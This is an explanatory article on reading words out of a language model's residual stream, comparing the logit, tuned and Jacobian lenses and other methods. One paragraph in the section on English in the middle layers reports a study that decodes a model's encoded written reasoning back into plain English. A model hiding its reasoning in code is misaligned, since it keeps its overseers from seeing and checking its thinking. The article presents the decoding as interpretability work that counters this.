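# Token directions in the residual stream: what decoded words show about a language model's unspoken computation

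## What does it mean for a direction to stand for a token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. In between, it does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Nobody has a ready translation for most of these numbers, but some can be translated into words. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) can take the numbers the model holds partway through its work and turn them into a ranked list of vocabulary entries. The list sometimes contains words that the model never writes. Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives an example in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five on request. The list includes "halfway" and "done", though neither word is in the prompt or the answer.

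How much we can learn from a list of decoded words depends on what it means for a direction inside the model to stand for a word. We start at the end of the model, where the answer is a matter of definition.

### From text to logits

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, splits the end of "crookedly" into the tokens "ook" and "edly". Each token has a row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the model looks it up to get its starting point at that token's position in the text.

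Then come the layers, a few dozen of them in most models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions. With h for the vector at some position:

- h′ = h + attention(h)
- h_next = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and writes to. At any depth, the residual stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of this structure, describing the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and in which what a layer writes remains unless a later layer removes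 it.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. This is why people who study the stream usually talk about directions rather than individual coordinates.

After the last layer, two steps turn the stream into a prediction. First, the final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size, since the vector gets longer as the layers add to it. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three open models, measured growth in average length by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama over the five layers it sampled. Second, the model multiplies the rescaled vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit,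 which is the inner product of its row and the rescaled vector (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates).

logit of token i = u_i · norm(h)

Exponentiating every logit and dividing by the total gives the probabilities.

At the last layer, the direction that stands for the token "cat" is the row u_cat of the unembedding matrix. Normalization aside, moving the current state along u_cat raises the logit of "cat" more than moving it the same distance in any other direction. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too, so one can calculate how much each earlier layer contributed to it. This account of the last layer is exact. At a middle layer, the stream still has further layers to pass through, so researchers need a lens (a fixed map from that layer's vectors to vocabulary scores) to supply the token directions.

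### The same token on the way in

In many models, the embedding row for "cat" is nearly at right angles to the unembedding row, which scores "cat" as a possible output.

The unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, despite its name. Elhage and Nanda's group explain why with a model that has no layers, only an embedding followed by an unembedding. The best such a model can do is predict the next token from the current one. The input vector for "Barack" should therefore score highly against the output row for "Obama", but there is no reason for it to score highly against the output row for "Barack".

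Some models nonetheless use a single matrix for both jobs, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Gemma tie their matrices, while OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep two. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters use one matrix, and those with 8 billion or more use two. Tying is attractive for small models because it saves parameters. In Pythia 70M, which keeps two matrices, they hold over 73 percent of all parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that still tie their matrices.

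Lopardo's group measured the cosine similarity between each token's rows in the input and output matrices of an untied version of OLMo-1B. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.012, and it rose to only 0.574 after they fitted the best linear map from one matrix to the other. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, also found that the input and output vectors of the same token were largely orthogonal in several untied models.

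When one matrix has to serve for both input and output, training shapes it more for output. After linear alignment, the shared matrix of a tied OLMo-1B had a similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. The group traces this bias to early training, when the error signal from the output end is much stronger, and they could reduce it by scaling up the signal from the input end. So a token direction belongs to the output side whether or not a model ties its matrices. It pushes the model toward producing a word, and may have little to do with how the model represents that word when reading it.

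### Three words in two dimensions

A simple hypothetical model has a two-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of three tokens and no normalization. Its unembedding rows are cat (1, 0), dog (0.6, 0.8) and run (0, 1), all of length 1. Its final state is (2, 0.5).

| Token | Inner product with (2, 0.5) | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 |
| dog | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
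| run | 0 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Dog has the second-highest score, 1.6. But suppose the layers built this state by adding two units of cat, half a unit of run and no dog, which gives exactly (2, 0.5). Dog then scores high only because its vector overlaps with cat's. That overlap contributes 1.2 of the 1.6, and without it dog would score 0.4, below run.

The state alone does not show that it contains cat and run and no dog. The same point is also 1.625 units of cat plus 0.625 units of dog, or 3.33 units of dog minus 2.17 units of run, although the last requires a meaning for "minus run". Infinitely many combinations use all three tokens. All of these fit the numbers (2, 0.5) equally well, and only the earlier or later steps of the computation could favour one over another.

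### More tokens than dimensions

Real models also have many more tokens than dimensions. *VASAE* (2026) lists 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions for GPT-2 small, and 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), and Guha lists 2,880 dimensions for its residual stream, so it has about seventy tokens per dimension.

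At most 2,880 vectors can be at right angles to one another in 2,880 dimensions, so the rest must overlap with some of the others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a known lower bound on the largest overlap. Among ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an inner product, ignoring sign, of √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))) or more. This bound is 0.5 for three vectors in two dimensions (the example above has pairs at 0.6 and 0.8) and about 0.036 for GPT-2 small, so the unavoidable overlap between tokens is slight in high dimensions. When Liu and colleagues measured the unembedding rows of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, in line with that estimate.

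An average like this hides the pairs that matter most to someone reading a list of words. Guha found that the input vectors of "cat", "Cat" and "cats" point in much more similar directions than those of unrelated tokens do. Where output rows cluster in the same way, a word near the top of a list will raise related words too, as "cat" raised "dog".

Because there are many more token directions than dimensions, the directions can together span the entire stream, meaning that any vector can be written as a weighted sum of them. If they do, we learn nothing about a vector from the fact that it can be written this way, since the same is true of noise. The directions need not cover the stream evenly, however. Elhage and Nanda's group found that in wide models the embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a fairly small share of the dimensions, so some changes to the stream barely affect the ranking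 of tokens.

Describing a vector as a sum of token directions is informative if only a few directions are needed, or if those directions can be shown to affect the model's computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the first condition to define its central object. Its token vectors outnumber the dimensions, so it allows only sums of a small number of them, typically no more than 25. The weights must also be non-negative, which rules out recipes that subtract a token, like the one with minus run.

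### Superposition

Tokens have to share the space with the many other properties of a text that a model presumably tracks, such as its tense, its language, or whether its code has a bug. Interpretability researchers call these properties features, and much of the field works from the hypothesis that each feature corresponds to a direction in the stream. In superposition, a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

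Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active together, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was only rarely active, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In that arrangement the features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours appear faintly active too. Rare features interfere less often because they are seldom active together. The group cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that a good deal does, at least for the unembedding rows.

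Guha estimates that the residual stream of Llama 2 7B could hold about 40 million directions, compared with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 40 million figure is unreliable because it depends exponentially on how much overlap between directions the model tolerates, which Guha sets by a rule of thumb. But the stream probably still has room for far more directions than there are tokens, so very many directions could correspond to no token.

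To look for those, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors, using only a few parts from a large stock each time. Each part has a direction, called an SAE feature. Guha cites work from 2024 in which Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of these features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers have to work out what an SAE feature responds to before they can name it, whereas a token direction is already labeled with its token. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to forget that the label might be wrong.

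### Decodable, used, correctly named

A word is decodable if a reader with a suitable map can recover it from the stream, so decodability depends on both the stream and the reader. Researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a labelled property. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in the course text *Lenses*, raise the worry that a probe's success may not reflect how the model does its own task. Reading the stream with the model's own unembedding matrix removes the extra classifier, but the same worry applies. For this reason, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* stops before the final layers, where the state should mostly align with the unembedding direction of the answer. That alignment would reflect the answer the model is about to output and would reveal little about how the model worked it out.

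A model uses a direction if changing the residual stream along that direction changes what the model computes. Researchers test this by editing the stream partway through the model and running the remaining layers. There are a few standard edits, and the two-dimensional example can illustrate each one.

- **Steering** adds a chosen direction to the stream. Adding one unit of dog to (2, 0.5) gives (2.6, 1.3), and dog draws level with cat at 2.6.
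- **Ablation** removes a direction. Taking out everything that lies along dog leaves (1.04, −0.78). Dog's logit falls to 0, and cat's drops from 2 to 1.04.
- **A swap** exchanges the vector's coordinates on two token directions and leaves the rest of the vector as it was. Exchanging 1.625 of cat and 0.625 of dog gives (1.6, 1.3), so that dog now leads cat by 2 to 1.6. Run rises from 0.5 to 1.3 along the way, because dog's vector overlaps with run's as well.

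Edits to a token direction in the residual stream prove nothing at the last layer, because the model computes the logits directly from the stream. They are informative at earlier layers, because later layers may or may not use what the edit changed.

Decoding and editing don't settle the separate question of whether the word correctly names what the direction represents. In the ablation example, someone who suspected that the model was representing dogs would find "dog" second in the list, remove the dog direction, and see the output change. Both checks would seem to confirm the suspicion, even though in our example the layers built the state from cat and run.

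Conversely, a model can use information when no corresponding word appears in the decoded list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which Claude read the same passage for two different tasks. When asked to continue the passage, Claude correctly used a past-tense verb, but "past" never appeared in the decoded list. "Past" did appear when Claude was asked about the time of the events. The tense must have been in the model's state both times, because the continuation used it correctly.

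Changing a direction supports the name we give it if the change affects more than the word itself. If a direction in a middle layer represents a dog, then substituting it for the cat direction should change the model's answer to a question about what noise the animal makes, not just make the token "dog" more likely.

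## How are token directions found in the middle layers?

A lens reads words from a middle-layer state h by replacing the layers between h and the unembedding matrix W_U with something simpler. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all end with the model's own normalization and unembedding, and differ only in what they do to h before that. In the formulas, softmax turns logits into probabilities.

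| Lens | Formula | What stands in for the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W_U norm(h)) | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W_U norm(A h + b)) | A matrix and a constant, trained to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W_U norm(J h)) | A matrix of average derivatives |

### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the final state equals the middle layer's state h plus everything the later layers add, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. Each token therefore has the same direction at every layer, which is its row of the unembedding matrix W_U.

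In GPT-2, the top guesses in the early layers were nonsense or loosely plausible words. They then settled on the final prediction, often well before the last of the 48 layers. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early guess was "oreceptor", and later guesses converged on "oregressive".

The lens could fail even on a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 does. As *interpreting GPT* points out, such a model could rotate the vector at each layer before doing anything else, which would lose no information but make the lens output gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why trained models mostly don't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates is the easy default. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over one big one. These are only tendencies, and some models show them less strongly than GPT-2 does.

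By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the logit lens extracted little from the GPT-Neo models, and that keeping the model's last layer as part of the decoder helped only somewhat. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

They also found that the lens favours certain words whatever the text. To measure this, they averaged its probabilities over many positions and compared the result with the model's own average output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, measured as KL divergence (which is zero when two distributions are identical). By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore rank high in a GPT-Neo readout largely regardless of the prompt.

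### The tuned lens

The tuned lens multiplies h by a learned matrix A, because the coordinates drift with depth, and adds a learned constant b, because the later layers may add something far from zero on average. Belrose and colleagues start A at the identity and train A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final output, while keeping the model frozen. They train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 65 million tokens in all. The token directions are the rows of W_U A.

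In models of up to 20 billion parameters, this lens came much closer to the final prediction than the logit lens, with far less bias. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

This training target is limited by its underlying assumption that every layer holds a draft of the next token. Suppose a model is working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and the state at some layer represents a spider. A lens trained this way scores better if it outputs "eight" as soon as that answer can be guessed from the state, so "spider" may never reach the top of its list of decoded words.

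In early layers, the tuned lens may read little from the state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that, over the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, and its token directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. Without the constant b, the two lenses gave nearly the same readouts in these layers, so the tuned lens's better predictions there came from b, a vector that is the same for every prompt.

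### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from what happens when h changes slightly. A small change at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final state at that position and at later ones. To first order, the shift is the change multiplied by a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of h. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

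J_ℓ = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives pseudocode for the calculation.

1. Sample 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text like the model's pretraining data. Run each sequence through the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate i of the final state and add up its values over all positions in the sequence. A single backward pass then gives the derivative of that sum with respect to the stream at every layer and position. Attention only looks back, so a change at position t affects only t and later positions, and only those contribute.
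3. Average the derivatives over the positions t. This gives row i of the matrix for this sequence, at every layer at once.
4. Repeat for every coordinate. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, which can run in batches.
5. Average the matrices over the sequences, entry by entry.

Step 2 sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If every pair of positions has equal weight, this difference only multiplies J by a constant, which the normalization cancels.

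The result is one matrix per layer, obtained without labels or a training objective. The token directions are the rows of W_U J. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score of a token w with the normalization included:

score of w = ⟨Jᵀ Γᵀ u_w, h⟩ / r(J h)

Here u_w is the token's row of W_U, Γ holds the learned scaling of each coordinate, and r is the root-mean-square size of J h. Since r is the same for every token, the ranking depends only on the inner products between h and the token directions.

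A two-word example shows the correction. Let the rows of W_U be cat (1, 0) and run (0, 1), leave out normalization, and let the state at a middle layer be (0, 1). The logit lens gives cat a score of 0 and run a score of 1, so it reads "run". Now suppose that the later layers always apply

J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

which is a quarter turn clockwise. The state becomes (1, 0) and the model outputs "cat". The J-lens applies the same turn before scoring, so it reads "cat" as well. At this layer its direction for cat is (0, 1), exactly where the logit lens has run, and its direction for run is (−1, 0).

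A tuned lens would learn the same turn in this example, because the later layers do the same thing in every context. In real models, what the later layers do varies with context.

### What the averaging keeps

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the prompt's particular use of the concept. A spider representation may raise the probability of "eight" in a question about legs and of "web" in a story about a barn. In both prompts, it also makes the model more likely to output "spider" if the word becomes relevant later.

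Averaging over prompts separates these effects. Suppose a nudge along some direction raises the score of "cat" by 0.5 in each of ten prompts, and also raises the score of one other word by 2, a different word each time. In each prompt, the other word's score rises four times as much as that of "cat". Averaged over all ten prompts, the score of "cat" rises by 0.5 and that of each other word by 0.2.

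Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive in general. They write the strength of the lens's response to a direction v of length 1 as a product:

|J v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The term a(v) is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on later states. The other two terms lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ measures how closely the directions of the effects at different later positions agree, and ρ_c does the same across contexts. Averaging keeps information about a document's topic because the topic has a fairly steady effect on what follows. Information about word type changes from token to token, so it tends to cancel. The group confirmed this on a small artificial prediction task, where they could adjust how steady each hidden variable was and predict how the lens would respond.

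A direction can therefore have a strong effect in every context and still not show up in the lens. Suppose the later layers in the cat-and-run example made a quarter turn clockwise in half of all contexts and anticlockwise in the other half. The average J would be the zero matrix, even though the later layers pass the state on at full strength in every context. Ostrow and colleagues stress that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, and they illustrate the mismatch in four open language models. They also propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave of chosen frequency. These lenses would pick up effects that alternate from token to token, and at frequency zero they give the ordinary average.

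Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the average differently in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. If the activations followed a Gaussian distribution, J would be exactly the matrix that a least-squares regression finds when it predicts the average of the current and later final states from h. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the J-lens causal and the tuned lens's objective correlational, but in the Gaussian case a causal average and a correlational fit would give the same matrix. The lenses would then differ mainly in what they predict, which is the next token for the tuned lens and the current and later final states for the J-lens.

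Ostrow and colleagues object to the argument because activations aren't Gaussian, since a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues derive the resulting error themselves, and their measurements on Qwen3-8B show that it shrinks in layers closer to the output. The regression view is therefore probably a fair approximation in late layers but a poor one in early layers.

### Which lens finds the unspoken word?

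There is no ground truth for what a middle layer represents, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses prompts with a known intermediate, a concept that the model must work out but that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. Six sets of prompts cover multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. Every intermediate is a single-token word, and the researchers chose in advance which position to read.

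Pass@k is the fraction of intermediates that appear among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. The lens's overall score is the area under the curve of pass@k against log k over a range of k. It is scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first would score 1.

The J-lens came first on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-hop questions and associations, and substantially on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a period or a newline, so a lens designed to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else.

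One multi-hop prompt, which has the answer "red" and Mars as the intermediate step, shows how each lens typically behaves. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens produces "red" from layer 38 onward. The J-lens produces "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produces "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah".

Anyone can try something similar on an open model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" with Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 through 24.

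The pass@k test is a fair way to rank lenses, but it scores all of them leniently. A hit at one layer counts in full even if the readout is noise at every other layer, and all the intermediates are words that a token lens can decode. The developer also wrote the prompts and tested its own model. However, it has released the prompts and code, and outside groups have since run their own tests.

### The worst predictor of the next token

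The lenses ranked in the reverse order on how well they matched the model's actual next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the J-lens benefits from not favouring the next token. The J-lens averages effects over many later positions, whereas a lens that shows the final answer early hides the intermediate steps. Editing the J-lens's directions also changed the output more than editing those of the other lenses. The paper's argument is reasonable given the pass@k results, but it means that good prediction can't serve as evidence for a J-lens readout. That evidence has to come from cases where the intermediate steps are known and from edits.

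The lenses differ in their directions as well as their decoded words. In the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens directions are nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses. Between roughly layers 38 and 58, their cosine similarity with the logit lens directions rises from near zero to about 0.7, though the two lenses still rarely give the same top word. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge.

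### How much the recipe matters

The researchers tried several other ways of building J:

- taking derivatives of the next-to-last layer's output, which is their default for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or of the last layer's, which sometimes added noise
- holding attention patterns fixed, so that a nudge can change what moves between positions but not where the model attends
- counting only the effect on the current position, or only the effects on later ones
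- using medians in place of means, or leaving out unusual positions and prompts

Most of these variations made little difference. Taking the mean and using the next-to-last layer as the target recovered intermediates slightly better. Restricting the text to a narrower distribution did not meaningfully improve the results.

The lens also doesn't need much text. It beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 prompts, and going up to 1,000 brought only modest gains. This may be partly because a single 128-token sequence contains 8,256 pairs of a position with itself or a later one.

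Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B a small share of those pairs accounts for most of the total effect. When they rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs, the average number of layer-and-position cells with a known intermediate in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the top 1 percent, it fell to 16.5. The filter didn't help on multi-hop prompts. They describe the work as still in progress.

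### The J-space

A ranked readout contains many near-duplicates because related words raise one another's scores. To list what is active, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead approximates the residual stream vector h as closely as possible with a sum of a few token directions, each with a non-negative weight.

The J-space at a layer is the set of all vectors that equal such a sum exactly. With v_i for the J-lens direction of token i, and a limit of k tokens, it contains every vector of the form

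Σ a_i v_i, with all a_i ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

The limit k on the number of directions is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers usually set it to 25, based on how many directions they observed to be meaningfully active at once. The point of the J-space nearest to h is called its J-space component, and the remainder is the non-J-space component. Trying every set of 25 tokens would take far too long, so the researchers use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one direction at a time. At each step, it picks the direction that best matches the unexplained part of h and adjusts the weights of the chosen directions. The result is a good approximation, but it isn't guaranteed to be the nearest point.

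The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of k directions. Each cone contains every non-negative mixture of its k directions. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a linear subspace, because adding two of its members or negating one can give a vector outside it.

The three-word vocabulary of cat (1, 0), dog (0.6, 0.8) and run (0, 1) illustrates this. J is the identity at the last layer, so these rows are also the J-lens directions there. With k = 1, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one through each word's vector. It contains cat and run, but not their sum (1, 1) or minus cat (-1, 0). The point in the J-space closest to the state (2, 0.5) is (2, 0), on the cat ray, so the state's J-space component is two units of cat and the remainder is (0, 0.5).

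The J-space depends on the lens and on k, so the researchers also define a distance between two J-spaces. They measure how far typical activations lie from each one, and count the two as close if these distances nearly match. Two lenses with different token directions could therefore pick out almost the same part of the residual stream.

### Newer lenses

Some recent lenses keep some of the model's own layers instead of replacing them all with a matrix. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studies Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and then ends with two transformer blocks called the coda. The paper's coda lens sends each intermediate state through those two blocks before the unembedding, much as nostalgebraist's lens for GPT-Neo kept the last layer.

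The geometric lens, introduced in Ma and Wolfinger's *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), runs a state through all the remaining layers but forces each position to attend only to itself, so the state receives no further information from the context. It labels the state with the resulting word, on the assumption that this word is what the state means. The lens needs no training or sample text. Because the layers are nonlinear, it does not give each token a fixed direction.

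Ma and Wolfinger tested the geometric lens with prompts such as one that swaps the names of Marseille and Lyon, then asks where the Louvre is. Most models answered with one of the two distracting cities more than 90 percent of the time. Instead of using the model's answer, the researchers took the lens's top word at layer 20. On Phi-2, when the correct city was Berlin, the geometric lens got 49 percent right. The logit lens got none right, and Patchscopes, a method that inserts the state into a different prompt and lets a model continue, got 13 percent. Across four models and three cities, the geometric lens was always first or tied for first.

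But they chose layer 20 because the geometric lens tended to give correct facts around that depth, so the comparison favours it. They left out the tuned lens and the J-lens. Their reason for excluding the J-lens was that its decomposition isn't unique and depends on the sparsity level. That is true of decomposing a state into J-space tokens, but the J-lens's ranked readout is unique and has no sparsity setting. They also didn't edit any activations, so it's still unknown whether the words the geometric lens finds correspond to anything the model uses.

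Other new lenses aim at concepts longer than one token. The J-lens has no direction for "photosynthesis" and can show only the fragment "phot". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore adds a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that stop just before w would naturally appear. The researchers average the model's states at the end of those passages to get μ_w, and then calculate

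t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages and λ is a small stabilising constant. The direction t_w separates contexts in which the model is about to say w from those in which it isn't. It would approximate the J-lens direction if activations were Gaussian, by the same argument that Yan and colleagues use.

In a test with 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well on single tokens and much worse on longer words, while the template lens performed about the same at every length. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers. It also needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word, and someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand.

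The oracle lens, which the same researchers built for Claude Haiku 4.5, uses phrases instead of a fixed vocabulary. One additional model learns to turn a phrase into a template direction, and another learns to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation. On held-out conversations, the phrases accounted for an average of 31 percent of the variance after rescaling to even out the spread across directions. When Haiku read a piece of buggy code, one of the proposed phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug more fully than any single token could.

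## Which words can be read out, and at what depth?

The words that the logit lens first decoded from GPT-2's middle layers were guesses at the next token and almost never looked like the input. *interpreting GPT* reports that, by its preferred measure, the state looks more like the final output than the input token after a single layer. Other researchers then applied the same projection to a model's fixed weights. Geva and colleagues (2021, 2022) found that the vectors a feed-forward layer writes into the stream tend to promote groups of related tokens, and Dar and colleagues then read whole weight matrices in terms of the vocabulary. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined the states again and found English words in the middle layers of Llama 2 while the model was working in other languages.

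### English in the middle layers

Almost 90 percent of Llama 2's training text was English, and about 0.13 percent was Chinese. Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts whose next word is obvious and is a single token in both Chinese and English. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese equivalents and then gives a fifth, "fleur", for the model to translate. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a Chinese word or fill in a missing one. They used the logit lens at the last position of each prompt to track the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English counterpart through the layers. They avoided the tuned lens because its training toward the final, non-English output would have removed the signal they were looking for.

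In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The lens spread its probabilities almost evenly over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits (15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely). Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rose sharply. It then declined as the Chinese word's probability slowly rose, overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. The pattern was the same at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, that word rose alongside its English equivalent. When it had to repeat a German, French or Russian word, the English equivalent still rose first.

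Llama may translate the prompt into English, find the answer and translate it back. The group prefers a different explanation, in which the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with the logit lens, because its output is limited to vocabulary entries. Even a language-neutral representation of a flower must be decoded as a word in some language, and that word is "flower" if the representation overlaps most with the English row. "Dog" scored high in the two-dimensional example for the same reason. On either explanation, the English word is decodable, but the readout doesn't show that the model uses it.

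Later studies suggest that the English stage depends on training. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) decoded the first token of three models' written reasoning on science questions in English and Japanese, competition mathematics and coding. Qwen-3 shifted to English at earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, two models adapted to Japanese. Japanese tokens had high probability from the early layers, which the researchers take as a sign that reasoning in Japanese is more than a late change of wording. They caution that evidence from the logit lens is suggestive, not causal.

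The logit lens can recover English words even when a model's output is encoded. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) studied a model that writes its reasoning in an encoded form. While the model was partway through an encoded word, the logit lens often gave the plain English word, most reliably around layer 58. The researchers joined these words, removed repeats and used a small model to paraphrase them into a legible paragraph.

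*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes a competing hypothesis that large models, which have more language-specific neurons, rely more on a separate subspace for each language than on a shared one. This would help explain why a model can state a fact correctly in one language but not in another. If the hypothesis is right, the English words decoded from Llama 2 may be weak evidence about larger models.

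In at least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, English words can be read out even when the prompt is in Chinese. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when the model is asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the words decoded from its middle layers include "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer, 大. The English word "Chinese" also appears, which would fit a model that represents the meaning and the language of its answer separately.

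### Words in the weights

Some of Claude's weights look as if they combine a meaning with a language. To read weights as words, one starts from the fact that a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons. As Zhang and colleagues set out, each neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it writes to the stream:

output = Σ s_j v_j

Here s_j is the activation of neuron j on the current input, and v_j is its value vector, which is the same for every input. So, without running a prompt, we can multiply v_j by the unembedding matrix, or by W_U J at a middle layer, to find the tokens that neuron j promotes whenever its activation is positive.

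*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to transcoders, networks that learn to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few active features at a time. Each feature has an encoder direction, which it reads from, and a decoder direction, which it writes to. One feature's encoder direction decodes to the word for water in several languages and to common French words such as "avec" and "dans". Its decoder direction decodes to "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The feature apparently detects the concept of water in French text and writes the start of the French word. Similar features write the first letters of "amour" and "jeu".

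A feature for addition is active when a sum ends in 95. Its encoder gives numbers ending in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. Only sums ending in 95 clearly belong to both groups. The feature's decoder promotes those sums and suppresses nearby numbers.

Attention heads can also be legible. One head attends from British spellings such as "colour" back to nearby mentions of Commonwealth countries. Its query weights, which help determine what it attends to, decode to British spellings, and its output weights decode to words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". The researchers speculate that this head helps the model track a speaker's nationality.

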